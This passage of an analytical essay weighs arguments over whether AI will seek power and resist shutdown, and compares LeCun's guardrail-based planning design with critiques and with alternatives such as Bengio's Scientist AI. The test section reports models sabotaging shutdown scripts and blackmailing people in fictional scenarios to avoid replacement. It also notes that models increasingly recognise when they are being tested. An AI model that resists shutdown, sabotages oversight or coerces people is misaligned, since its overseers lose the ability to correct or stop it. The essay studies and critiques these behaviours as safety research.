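They used a Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions made one after another. It has a finite set of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward for being in each state. A reward function lists all of these rewards and represents the agent's goal. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing the actions that bring the most reward over time. The discount rate, γ, lies between 0 and 1, and a value near 1 gives distant rewards almost as much weight as immediate ones.

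Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V*(s, γ) is the most reward the agent can collect from state s onwards, counting later rewards for less. R(s) is the reward for s, which the formula subtracts because the agent is already in s and can't affect that reward. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. The fraction at the front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

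Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has been shut down stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2, the average reward. An agent that can either stay where it is or move permanently to a second state has a power of 2/3, because the larger of two random rewards averages 2/3.

The main theorem is about what is best under most reward functions. Suppose an agent maximizes only its long-run average reward and can end up in one of three states forever: switched off, making coffee or playing chess. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these states in six ways. Shutdown is best in two of them, and staying on is best in the other four. With 1,000 possible final states, all with different rewards, shutdown would be best in only one of every 1,000 assignments.

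Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this. The rewards in any reward function can be reassigned among the states in different ways. If one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, the larger set is best under at least as many of these reassignments as the smaller one, subject to some technical conditions. Shutdown is usually a single state that the agent can't leave, so agents that maximise average reward tend to avoid it. In some Pac-Man situations, for example, going left means immediate death and going elsewhere leaves thousands of outcomes open. Most reward functions favour staying alive, even though most look nothing like the game's real scoring system.

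This shows that Zador and LeCun were wrong if they meant that self-preservation has to come from natural selection. The theorem is still weaker than Russell's remark about "any goal whatsoever", since some reward functions do make shutdown the best outcome. It has several other limits too:

- It covers only optimal policies in a finite world that the agent can observe completely. The AI systems that people train are rarely optimal, and they usually see only part of their surroundings.
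- It counts every reassignment of rewards equally, whereas designers usually try to choose good rewards. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, but think it may still be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.
- Gaining power isn't always the best move. In one of their examples, the action that leads to more power is a detour for most goals and is optimal only a third of the time.
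- It doesn't show that a power-seeking agent would disempower anyone else. They suggest that such agents would gather resources at others' expense, but they call this a conjecture.

They state plainly that they haven't proved that superintelligent AI would seek power.

### From a useful goal to a catastrophe

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that even this theorem leaves most of the case for catastrophe unproved. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he separates Bostrom's claim that power would help agents achieve many different goals from the further claim that many agents would therefore pursue it. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare.

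The argument for existential risk needs a third claim, that many agents would seek so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. Many people want a pay rise, but hardly any of them seek total control of the world. LeCun's answer about safeguards is similar, because it also relies on other values outweighing a tempting subgoal. But Thorstad got his values from a human upbringing, and it is an open question whether training gives a machine anything as reliable.

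Thorstad also criticises how the theorem counts states. Suppose engineers replaced the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a huge network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland were large enough, most reward functions would favour going there. Either building Dreamland would be an easy fix for the danger, or a sensible agent would see that Dreamland is much like shutdown, in which case we can learn little about what the agent will do by counting states. I think this is a serious problem for anyone using the theorem to estimate a probability.

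Thorstad's other objection is to the reassigned rewards. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those numbers would describe a robber, but that doesn't mean he nearly became one, because his upbringing made some values much more likely than others. An AI's training should do the same. The theorem doesn't model training, so it can't be used to predict which goals a real system is likely to acquire.

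Another philosopher, J. Dmitri Gallow, asked what follows if an agent's desires are random. According to *The Veto Variable*, he argues that random desires would bias an agent towards certain choices without guaranteeing any of them. According to Thorstad, Gallow also found that agents may favour keeping their options open, but doubts this would lead them to disempower humanity. Doing so might close off options, for instance by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with. Gallow concludes that nobody can predict dangerous power-seeking without assuming more about the agent's desires.

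Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for many goals. But he thinks the claim may not predict much, because we can't always tell which of an agent's options gives it more power unless we know its final goals. The claim predicts more about an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, so it would be a better guide to the behavior of a superintelligence than to that of an AI office assistant.

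Much therefore depends on the goals that training produces. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. It also learned to value the keys themselves, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. He doubts that an advanced language model would make such a crude mistake. He asked GPT-4o whether it would act like the AI in an example of Russell's, which tries to cure cancer by giving everyone tumours to test treatments on. It refused, giving sensible moral reasons.

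That answer shows that the model could predict how people would judge the plan. It is weaker evidence of how a model would act as an agent with a task to finish, because an agent can know a moral rule and still break it, as people do. Punishing bad behaviour in training may not prevent power-seeking. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns that power-seeking often produces results that earn rewards, so negative feedback could accidentally teach a system to seek power more discreetly.

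### Tests on current models

Since 2025, researchers have tested whether models act to preserve themselves or their goals, and some models do. In May 2025, Palisade Research reported that OpenAI's o3 model had sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to keep working through a set of maths problems. It did so in 7 of 100 runs when instructed to allow the shutdown, and in 79 of 100 without that instruction. *Instrumental Convergence*, an online research summary, reports a shutdown resistance rate above 90% for xAI's Grok 4.

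In June 2025, Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers. Each acted as an office agent in a fictional company, with access to information that it would be replaced and to damaging information about the person responsible. Many of the models tried blackmail, at rates of up to 96%. Some also acted against the company when its goals conflicted with their assigned goals, even when nobody planned to replace them.

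Critics object that the prompts and the design of the tests produce this behaviour. In Palisade's test, one instruction told the model to finish its work and another told it to accept shutdown, so a model that kept working may only have misjudged which instruction took priority. Two researchers at Google DeepMind, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, checked this by telling models clearly that shutdown took priority, and the models complied. Palisade later tried clearer instructions of its own and found that most models resisted less, but a few, including Grok 4, still resisted shutdown.

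This evidence partly supports both LeCun and Russell. As Russell would expect, the models resisted shutdown to finish an ordinary task, although nobody had deliberately given them a survival instinct. A clear instruction usually prevented this, much as LeCun's brakes would. But someone had to include that instruction, and the first version of Palisade's test shows how easily someone could mistake an unclear prompt for a clear one.

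In the blackmail tests, Anthropic deliberately left the models few ways to protect themselves except blackmail, and it said it had seen no such behaviour in real use. The models may also have been acting out a familiar story in which a threatened computer turns on its owners. But Claude Opus 4 blackmailed more often when it stated that the situation was real (55% of the time) than when it stated that it was a test (about 7%). This suggests it was not just acting, although what a model writes about its situation may not reflect what drives its behaviour.

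The behaviour could still be harmful if it were copied from stories, and such copying would also weaken the argument from evolution. An LLM learns from text by people, who have a survival instinct, so it could pick up their habits of self-preservation without natural selection or deliberate design.

These tests show what models did in short, artificial situations, not that any model has a lasting wish to survive. Newer models may be harder to test, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models had become more likely to recognise when they were being tested. In May 2026, Bengio was nevertheless warning about machines with their own "preservation goals", as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported.

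LeCun said that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had done what people asked of them. The same is true of Russell's coffee robot, which is dangerous because its instructions leave out everything else people care about.

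## LeCun's design for safe AI and the objections to it

Instructions leave out some concerns, and LeCun wants to build these into the machine. He calls his design objective-driven AI. The machine plans with a world model, a learned component that predicts how an action will change the state of the world. It uses these predictions to search for the plan that best does its task while respecting its guardrails.

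LeCun (2022) gives the fullest account of the design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. He calls it a position paper and says that almost all its ideas came from earlier work. The paper is mostly about making machines more capable and mentions guardrails only in passing. The slides for his 2024 Harvard lecture cover guardrails at greater length.

### The parts of the machine

The 2022 design has six modules:

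- *Perception* estimates the current state of the world from cameras and other sensors.
- The *world model* predicts the states that would follow a proposed series of actions.
- The *cost module* gives each state a single number, which LeCun describes as the machine's discomfort. Lower is better.
- The *actor* proposes actions and searches for the series with the lowest total cost.
- The *short-term memory* stores past, present and predicted states with their costs.
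- The *configurator* adjusts the other modules to suit the task.

The cost module has two parts. Engineers write the intrinsic cost, and the machine cannot alter it by learning. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* gives damage to the machine and violations of hard-coded rules as examples of what it would count. The other part, the critic, is a network that learns to predict future intrinsic cost, so that the machine doesn't have to simulate everything far ahead. The total cost of a state s is a weighted sum:

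C(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + … + uₖICₖ(s) + v₁TC₁(s) + … + vₗTCₗ(s)

The IC terms are intrinsic costs, the TC terms come from the critic, and the configurator sets the weights u and v.

To decide what to do, the machine estimates the current state, proposes some actions, predicts their results and adds up the costs. It revises the actions until it can't find a series with a lower total cost, carries out the first one or the first few, and starts again. Engineers call this model-predictive control, and similar methods have been standard in control engineering since the 1950s. LeCun's version differs in that the machine learns its world model and part of its cost function.

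A pure LLM writes token by token without such a search, so developers make it safer by training it on examples of good behaviour. In his conversation with Manyika, LeCun objected that there is always a "long tail" of prompts that this training didn't cover. A planner would instead check each plan as it makes it, so its guardrails could work in situations it wasn't trained for. In his slides, LeCun proposes a system for conversation that plans the content of its answer and then uses an LLM to put it into words. The guardrails would apply to the plan, so they might miss errors that the LLM introduces in the wording.

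### JEPA

LeCun wants the world model to be a joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which predicts an abstract description of what comes next instead of every pixel. In training, the system receives an earlier piece of video, x, and a later piece, y. Two networks called encoders turn them into lists of numbers, s_x and s_y, that summarise what they show. A third network, the predictor, tries to work out s_y from s_x. Its error is:

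D(s_y, Pred(s_x, z))

D measures how far the prediction is from the real summary, and z stands for what the system can't know in advance. If x shows a car approaching a fork in the road, s_x might include the car's position and speed but not the texture of the pavement. The value of z could represent whether the car turns left or right, and a planner could try both values to consider both futures.

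If the encoders produced the same numbers for every video, prediction would be perfect but useless. To prevent this "collapse", training rewards the encoders for keeping as much information as possible about the video. It also limits the information in z, which could otherwise contain the answer.

LeCun would stack several JEPAs, with the lower ones predicting the next moments in detail and the higher ones predicting hours ahead in outline. His Harvard slides give the example of a trip from New York University to Paris. The top level plans to reach the airport, the next plans to take a taxi, and a lower one plans to leave the office and go down to the street. Each level has its own guardrails. But in the 2022 paper, he calls this kind of planning a largely unsolved problem. He also leaves open how the configurator would learn to divide a task into smaller ones, and calls it the "most mysterious"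 part of the design.

Leaving out detail could make a system less safe, because a guardrail can only measure what is in the summary. A system that learns to ignore leaves moving in the wind might also ignore a toddler's small movements, since the toddler's next step is hard to predict too. As a partial remedy, LeCun's paper suggests training the system to predict particular things that engineers know are relevant to its tasks, but this works only for dangers the engineers have thought of.

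### A guardrail in numbers

LeCun's planning method with strict guardrails can be written as follows:

In LeCun's design, the AI chooses the actions a₀, …, a_{T−1} that minimise the sum of C_task(s_t) over the predicted states, subject to G_i(s_t) ≤ 0 for every guardrail i and every time t. It predicts each next state as s_{t+1} = Pred(s_t, a_t).

C_task measures how far the machine is from completing its task, or how long it is taking. G_i is positive when a state breaks guardrail i. In his slides, LeCun applies the guardrails to every predicted state, so a robot can't hit somebody on the way to a safe destination.

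Suppose a robot can deliver coffee in 20 seconds by passing 0.2 metres from a child, or in 35 seconds by passing at 1 metre. It loses 1 point per second, and the guardrail sets a minimum distance of 0.5 metres. The short route falls 0.3 metres short of that. Engineers can penalise each metre of shortfall or forbid any shortfall.

| Guardrail | Short route | Long route | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
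| Penalty of 40 per metre | 20 + 12 = 32 | 35 | Short |
| Penalty of 60 per metre | 20 + 18 = 38 | 35 | Long |
| Hard constraint | Excluded | 35 | Long |
| Hard constraint, but the world model wrongly predicts 0.55 metres | 20 | 35 | Short |

If the penalty is below 50, the time saved by passing close to the child outweighs it. A hard constraint rules out the short route no matter how much time it would save.

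LeCun's descriptions fit both kinds of guardrail. In the slides he calls guardrails "immutable objective terms", which sounds like penalties, but he also says the system must satisfy its objectives. The 2022 paper uses a weighted sum, and the configurator can change the weights. If the configurator lowered the weight from 60 to 40 because the coffee was urgent, the robot would take the short route. LeCun warned that letting the configurator adjust the intrinsic cost in complex ways might make the machine's basic drives, including the guardrails, hard to control. He suggested that it change only the weights, but in this example changing one weight is enough to put the child at risk.

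Hard constraints can leave a robot with no permitted action. If the child runs up and grabs the robot's leg, standing still and moving away slowly both break the rule. Engineers then have to specify which violation is least bad, which brings back the weighing the constraint was meant to avoid.

The last row of the table is more worrying. The constraint works exactly as written, but it applies to the predicted distance from the child, which may differ from the real distance.

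### Writing the rules

In the slides, LeCun answers the question of how to solve alignment partly by comparing it to law. He says people are "very familiar with designing objectives for human and superhuman entities", where the superhuman entities are presumably organisations such as companies. The comparison partly holds, because a speed limit leaves drivers free to choose where to go, just as a guardrail leaves the planner free to choose among safe plans.

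Guardrails could also be easier to enforce than laws. A driver can decide that arriving early is worth a speeding fine, but a planner with a hard constraint won't choose a plan it predicts will break the rule.

But guardrails are harder to write than laws. A law against reckless driving works because drivers and judges have roughly the same idea of recklessness, and a judge can deal with cases the lawmakers never imagined. A guardrail has to be a calculation that gives an answer for every state the machine might consider. Even the rule about 0.5 metres depends on software that recognises a child, and a planner could satisfy it by locking the child in another room. Companies, which seem to be LeCun's example, employ lawyers and accountants to find loopholes like this. A planner is designed to search for the permitted plan that best meets its objective, so it would look for loopholes without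 any intent to cheat.

LeCun has given different accounts of how people would repair a bad rule. In 2019 he told Russell that competent builders would include a way to add new terms to a machine's objective. The 2022 paper requires the intrinsic cost to be immune to both learning and "external modifications", so that the machine doesn't drift into bad behaviour. The two statements are compatible if he means that engineers would replace the cost module between versions, but nobody could alter it while the machine was in use. A machine with a faulty rule would then have to keep running with it until its makers could replace the module.

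### Learned costs and wrong predictions

The critic learns by taking a past state from memory and predicting the intrinsic cost that followed. Training reduces the squared difference between the predicted cost and the recorded one. A robot that has only carried coffee past adults has stored no states involving toddlers, so its critic's prediction about them would be a guess.

Machines could also learn costs by watching people and working out what they seem to want. But the same behaviour can fit several aims. A waiter who keeps away from children may be trying to protect them or to keep his shirt clean. A robot that wrongly inferred he was protecting his shirt would behave badly around children if it had no shirt to protect. LeCun's slides list learned costs among the problems still to solve.

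They also list planning with inaccurate world models. A planner makes prediction errors more dangerous because it chooses the plan that looks best, and a plan may look best only because the model is wrong about it. Suppose a robot's world model mistakes an unsafe route for a safe one once in 1,000 times. If the robot considers a single unsafe route, the risk of a mistake is 0.1%. If it considers 1,000 unsafe routes, all faster than the safe one, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is mistaken for safe is about 63% (1 − 0.999^1000). The robot will then choose an unsafe route because it is faster. Searching through more plans should make the machine more capable, but it also gives it more chances to find an unsafe plan that the model wrongly rates as safe.

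Engineers can add a safety margin. If they require a predicted distance of 0.6 metres instead of 0.5, the robot will reject the route wrongly predicted at 0.55. But if they require 1.1 metres, it will reject both routes and deliver nothing. LeCun's slides propose planning for the worst case, and he told Manyika that future AI should be able to predict how reliable its own predictions are. That would let a robot keep a wide margin only where its predictions are uncertain.

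He wanted systems to use this ability to explore, though. He said that when a system is unsure what an action will do, it should try it and learn from the result, as babies do when they throw toys from a high chair. This works for learning about gravity, but a robot that learned how close it can get to a child this way could hurt the child. A safe machine would need to know which experiments are harmless before running them.

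The design also has a fast mode in which the machine acts without planning. LeCun compares it to the quick, automatic thinking that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System 1. The machine trains a network to imitate its own plans, and that network then picks actions without using the world model or the cost module. LeCun included this mode because planning takes a lot of computation and the machine has only one world model to plan with. But a guardrail in the cost module can't stop an action that the module doesn't check beforehand. The network may have learned to keep its distance from children, but that would be a trained habit, much like the good behaviour trained into LLMs, which LeCun considers inadequate.

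### Byrnes's critique

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on the safety of brain-like AI, made the most detailed objection to the 2022 paper. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (May 2023), he argued that LeCun had left out the most important part of the design. LeCun's paper says the intrinsic cost determines how the machine behaves but only briefly suggests what to put in it, such as hunger, pain, curiosity and pleasure at seeing people happy.

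Several of those suggestions would give a machine reasons to seek control. If a low battery counts as hunger, a machine that expects people might refuse to charge it has a reason to flatter them or to find a way to charge without their permission. A curious machine has a similar reason if people might not give it anything interesting to do. Removing these drives may not help, because the machine may need curiosity to learn, and a useful goal such as designing a better solar cell can also give it a reason to seek control.

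LeCun hopes kinder drives will balance the selfish ones. His paper doesn't specify how to build them, so Byrnes made his best guess at a method. People would watch video from the robot and score each frame on five questions, including whether someone nearby was happy, someone was in pain, or anyone was praising the robot. Engineers would train a network to predict the scores, freeze it, and add it to the intrinsic cost.

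Byrnes then imagined a robot that straps people into beds and gives them heroin until they thank it. The robot would have company and praise, and the people would be happy and free of pain, so it would get a top score. He didn't claim that a robot would do exactly this, but he saw no strong reason to expect it to avoid all behavior of this kind.

Byrnes argues that two parts of the machine have to apply what they have learned to new situations. The scoring network has to judge scenes unlike any that people scored, and the critic has to judge plans unlike any the machine has tried. Errors in either would be bad in themselves, and the planner makes them worse because it searches for high scores and so tends to find the errors. In another of his examples, a robot that enjoys films of happy people edits one until its strange textures cause the scoring network to give it an absurdly high score.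 The robot might then resist anyone who tried to turn off the film.

I think this shows a weakness in hard-wired guardrails. Engineers can hard-wire a rule about distance because they can define distance, but nobody can write a formula for human happiness. They would have to train a network to recognise happiness and then freeze it, which would also preserve the network's mistakes.

A commenter on Byrnes's post objected that the intrinsic cost would receive the world model's summaries, not raw video. Byrnes agreed that this might reduce the first problem, but thought people would find the summaries harder to score. The summaries would also change as the world model learned, while the frozen network had been trained on the old ones. Another commenter suggested training extra networks to translate the summaries into text, and updating the world model slowly enough for people to keep up. A longer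 reply, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023), proposes changes to the architecture to address the problems Byrnes raised.

Byrnes does see an advantage in designs like LeCun's. Engineers would know which part of the machine predicted the world and which part judged plans, even if they couldn't interpret the numbers inside either. This knowledge would give safety researchers places to intervene.

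LeCun could fairly answer that a position paper leaves nearly everything vague. In the section on limitations, he writes that some flaws may turn out to be unsolvable within the design, and that making it work will probably take many years. Byrnes anticipated this reply, and compared the project to breeding a new intelligent species and leaving until later the question of whether it would care about people. He thinks researchers should stop work on the rest of the design until they have answered that question, because otherwise they might publish instructions for building a powerful machine before anyone knows how to make it kind. His argument is persuasive if the machine could do scientific research as well as people can, but a robot that learns to stack blocks with the same design could be a safe way to find out which guardrails fail.

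### Submission and maternal instincts

In August 2025 Hinton proposed giving AI "maternal instincts" (Rogelberg, 2025, *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models*), an idea that sounded quite close to LeCun's plan. He expected superintelligent AI to want to survive and to gain more control, so he thought people could not stay in charge of it. The only case he could think of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother (Fortune, 2025). "They will be the mothers, and we will be the babies," he said.

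LeCun replied on LinkedIn that Hinton was "basically proposing a simplified version" of objective-driven AI. TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts* reports that the two main guardrails LeCun wanted were submission to humans and empathy. He also wanted many simple rules. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* lists two of his examples: not running people over, and not swinging an arm near people, especially while holding a kitchen knife. He said these guardrails would be the AI equivalent of the instincts evolution gave animals.

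LeCun's design fits his argument that machines have no drive to dominate because evolution never gave them one. In the design, engineers choose the machine's drives instead of evolution, but its good behaviour then depends on how well they choose.

Hinton and LeCun disagreed more than LeCun's reply suggested. According to the website illuminem, Hinton had told CNN that trying to make AI "submit" was misguided, and that an AI that wasn't going to parent him would replace him. A mother cares about her baby but doesn't take orders from it, and she will take away a pair of scissors however loudly the baby objects. LeCun wants a machine that does what people tell it, which would leave them in charge of their own lives. Hinton's kind of AI would protect people from some of their own mistakes, but they might lose much of their power over the future. Some would call that an existential catastrophe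 even if everyone was well looked after.

LeCun's two main guardrails, submission to humans and empathy, can also conflict. If a man orders his robot to leave an injured stranger in the road, the robot can't both obey him and help the stranger. Engineers would have to decide which guardrail takes priority, and whose orders count when people disagree. If submission always takes priority, the robot will obey even cruel orders from its owner, but if empathy can override submission, the robot will sometimes disobey, and people will have to trust the network that recognises suffering.

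### Bengio's Scientist AI

Bengio and his colleagues proposed Scientist AI in a 2025 paper, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. The system is non-agentic. It has no part that pursues goals, and developers would train it to understand the world, not to act in it. One of its two parts generates theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities.

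In LeCun's terms, this is roughly a world model without an actor or a task cost. It has no task, such as delivering coffee, so Russell's reason why a robot would resist being switched off doesn't apply to it. Bengio and his colleagues hope it could help human scientists with research and act as a guardrail for other AI systems. For instance, before the coffee robot took the short route, the system could estimate the probability that the robot would pass within 0.5 metres of the child. If the probability was 30% and the limit was 1%, the robot would have to find another route.

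A probability is more useful here than a single predicted distance of 0.55 metres, because it shows how uncertain the system is. LeCun's slides also call for measuring uncertainty, so the two designs overlap. The main difference is that LeCun puts prediction, goals and guardrails into one machine, while Bengio uses a separate system, which does not have the goal of getting the coffee, to check the plan.

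Separating them doesn't solve every problem. Someone still has to define the "harm to a person" that the Scientist AI estimates, which is no easier in Bengio's design than in LeCun's. If the robot could submit thousands of plans until one passed, it would find the Scientist AI's mistakes, just as it would find mistakes in its own world model. A user could also turn the Scientist AI into an agent by asking which of many plans would make the most money and then carrying out that plan, perhaps automatically.

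LeCun's design has a practical advantage because people want machines that carry out tasks. A company that could buy a robot that plans and acts might not want to pay for a second system that only blocks harmful actions. Bengio accepts that others may build agents anyway, which is one reason he wants the Scientist AI to be able to act as a safeguard against them.

### What tests of JEPA have shown

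Robots can now plan with JEPA world models, at least on simple tasks. Meta's V-JEPA 2 used the planning loop LeCun described to move unfamiliar objects, with about 62 hours of robot data. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) explains that the researchers froze the encoder trained on video and trained a new predictor to estimate what a robot arm's camera would show after each movement. They trained it to predict both one step and several steps ahead, so that its errors would build up more slowly.

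*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) reports that planning each action took 16 seconds, about ten times faster than a comparable system that generates video. That is fast enough for a robot arm picking up a cup but too slow for a car that has to brake. The delay makes it tempting to use the fast mode, which has no guardrails, though faster computers and better search methods may reduce the need for it.

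In September 2026, Liu, Huang and colleagues pointed out in *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* that training a system to predict summaries doesn't by itself lead it to keep the information a robot needs. They therefore also trained their model to work out which action had caused each change, and to match its summaries to the physical position and motion of the robot or object. The model succeeded in 87% to 100% of attempts on three standard benchmark tasks and did about as well as an earlier JEPA model on a fourth. The tests measured only whether the system reached its goal, so they don't show whether it would avoid harm on the way.

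None of these results comes from LeCun's company, AMI Labs. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reported in July that the company was building world models meant to understand the physical world as a child or an animal does. The results are evidence that his general approach can work, but they don't show how capable or safe AMI Labs' systems are.

Some researchers have begun to study safety directly. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* proposes combining a JEPA model, which predicts progress and risk, with a separate safety shield for each type of robot. It states that "the JEPA world model does not provide a safety guarantee". The guardrail is therefore a second system that uses information about the robot's shape and limits and doesn't rely on the planner's learned costs.

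In November, Kim, Yuceel and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea in *JEPA-Shield*. They left a JEPA model unchanged and trained two smaller models to turn its summaries and the current image into physical quantities, such as how the robot would move and which areas were unsafe. A shield then checked the planner's candidate plans and final choice against physical limits, allowing for errors in these predictions. The system completed its tasks in 82.3% to 99.0% of attempts, with no observed violations of the limits.

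This is the closest thing so far to a test of the coffee example. The result supports LeCun's claim that a planner can work within strict limits, but Kim and colleagues had to add a good deal to the world model to get it. Their mathematical guarantee is also narrower than "safe by construction". It gives a probability of staying within the limits, and it holds only if new situations produce the same sort of errors that the team used to set the margins. It applies at the end of each block of actions, for a plan that the robot carries out without replanning. Seeing no violations also doesn't prove that they never happen, since a robot that broke its limits in 3% of runs would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 100 runs without a violation.

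Both papers treat safety as avoiding collisions and other physical failures. They don't test whether a planner would deceive people or resist being switched off. The robots in such experiments probably couldn't do either, because their world models cover how arms and objects move, not what people intend to do.

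## Whether AI can be made safe as aircraft were

The tests of JEPA planners covered a few simple robots. LeCun expects the rest of the safety work to come from building machines, testing them and fixing what goes wrong, as engineers did with jet airliners. According to Fortune, he said in June 2023 that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking how to make a turbojet safe in 1930, before anyone had invented one. His date was almost right, since Frank Whittle, a British engineer, applied for a patent on a turbojet in January 1930 but didn't get an engine to run until 1937.

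LeCun gave TIME another version of the analogy to answer the fear that the first superintelligent system will take over as soon as someone switches it on. He compared this to imagining that engineers in 1960 would build the first transatlantic jet, put a thousand people on board without testing it, and hope it didn't blow up. By July 2025 he was also using airliners to make a forecast, saying that an AI system was about as likely to do something dangerous to people as "the next jetliner you fly on" was to explode, according to Digital Watch's transcript. He presumably meant finished systems of the kind he wants to build, not the ones people use today.

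### How flying became safe

Flying is now very safe. Arnold Barnett, who studies air safety at MIT, and a colleague estimated that passengers had a 1 in 13.7 million chance of dying each time they boarded a commercial flight between 2018 and 2022. The risk was almost 40 times higher from 1968 to 1977, at about 1 in 350,000.

Jet travel was much less safe in its early years, despite testing. The first jet airliner, the British de Havilland Comet, entered service in 1952. De Havilland had pressurized a section of the cabin more than 16,000 times, each time simulating one flight. In January 1954 a Comet broke up over the Mediterranean, killing all 35 people on board. The airline grounded its Comets. Engineers didn't know the cause, so they made changes to guard against fire and other suspected faults. Flights resumed on 23 March, and sixteen days later another Comet broke up, killing 21 people.

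Investigators then put a whole Comet in a tank of water and raised and lowered its cabin pressure to imitate flights. Metal fatigue tore the cabin open after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights. The makers' own test section had lasted much longer because they had earlier exposed it to unusually high pressure. This happened to strengthen the metal around its weak points, so the section they tested was slightly different from the cabins passengers flew in.

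The aviation industry learned from crashes like these partly because of how they are investigated. Under international rules, the purpose of an inquiry is to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame, so pilots and engineers have less reason to withhold information. Investigators also have the evidence preserved by flight recorders.

Regulators also based numerical targets on past accident rates. The record was about one serious accident per million flight hours, and they estimated that failures of onboard systems caused about a tenth of these. A new airliner should do no worse, so all its systems together could cause at most one serious accident per 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an airliner had about 100 possible catastrophic system failures, and therefore limited each one to about once in a billion hours (10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹).

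No manufacturer can check a failure rate of one in a billion hours by flying, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Engineers calculate the rate from the known failure rates of parts, and they achieve it through redundancy. If each of two hydraulic systems fails once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But one event can sometimes disable every backup. In 1989 an engine on a DC-10 broke apart over Iowa and cut all three of the plane's hydraulic systems, and more than 100 people died.

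Finally, regulators can refuse to approve a design or ground one that is already in service. In March 2019 they grounded the Boeing 737 MAX worldwide after two crashes that killed 346 people. They acted too late to prevent the second crash, although investigators already suspected the flight-control software after the first.

In his answer to TIME, LeCun discussed the decades of fine tuning that made aircraft safe, but not the deaths involved. The magazine's editors added a note that the trial and error behind today's safety record had killed thousands of passengers.

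Trial and error worked in aviation because air crashes usually met four conditions:

- *Survivable.* A crash killed people on board, but everyone else could carry on and build a better aircraft.
- *Visible.* People knew that an airliner had crashed.
- *Understood.* Investigators could usually find out why.
- *Corrected before wider use.* Someone fixed the fault before many more people flew on the same design.

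### If the first failure is the last

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about AI as a threat to humanity, and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that people could not learn from the failure of a superintelligence because nobody would survive it. Engineers can safely let an AI fail and study the results only while it is too weak to overpower humanity, but they need those results to hold when it is strong and has options it never had in testing.

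Yudkowsky and Soares compare making AI safe to building space probes, which engineers can test on the ground but usually can't repair after launch. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because of an error that engineers could easily have fixed before launch. One piece of software gave figures in imperial units and another expected metric ones.

In LeCun's version of this argument, the machine takes over immediately, but the argument doesn't depend on speed. A system could work well for ten years and still cause a catastrophe if people couldn't undo its first serious failure.

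Small risks also add up if people take them often enough. Suppose each deployment of a powerful AI system carries a 0.1% chance of an irrecoverable failure, and the risks are independent. The chance of getting through 1,000 deployments without one is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. To raise it to 99%, developers would have to cut the risk of each deployment to about 1 in 100,000. A 0.1% failure rate would be terrible in aviation. Airlines operate about 40 million flights a year, so more than 100 would crash every day.

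The result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If the 0.1% is instead the chance that every copy of a system shares one fatal flaw, the chance of no catastrophe is 99.9% no matter how many copies people run. Real deployments would fall in between, because copies of one model share the same flaws, while each new model may bring new ones.

The calculation also leaves out learning. If developers halve the risk after every 100 deployments, the chance of avoiding an irrecoverable failure in 1,000 rises from 37% to about 82%. But they would have to learn from milder failures, since nobody would be left to study the irrecoverable one. Even a long safe record can be weak evidence, because a developer would need about 3,000 consecutive deployments without a failure to be 95% confident that the risk per deployment is below 0.1%.

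LeCun replies that milder failures will come first. In 2025 he said that human-level AI would not be "an event". He expects researchers to build something as smart as a rat or a cat first, which will give them "some time to figure out how to make those systems safe". If each new system is only a little more capable than the last, engineers never have to rely on tests of a much weaker machine. People can also study the failed attempts of systems that try to escape human control before they are strong enough to succeed.

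This is a good answer to anyone who expects a single leap from harmless software to a machine that can defeat humanity. It is less convincing if the machine can tell when its resistance would fail. Carlsmith worried about a misaligned system that behaves well until defiance is worth the risk. Such a system would look safe at every earlier stage.

Gradual progress can also have sudden effects. The Comet flew roughly twice as high as most propeller airliners, so its cabin had to hold much more pressure, and decades of experience at lower altitudes had not prepared its makers for the effects of that pressure. LeCun expects a bigger change, because he thinks a new kind of machine will replace LLMs. If he is right, some of what engineers learn from the failures of LLMs may not apply to their replacements.

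### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is probably the best test so far of whether weaker systems give useful warnings. To measure the full hacking ability of its models, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a set of hacking exercises in sandboxes and switched off some of its usual safeguards.

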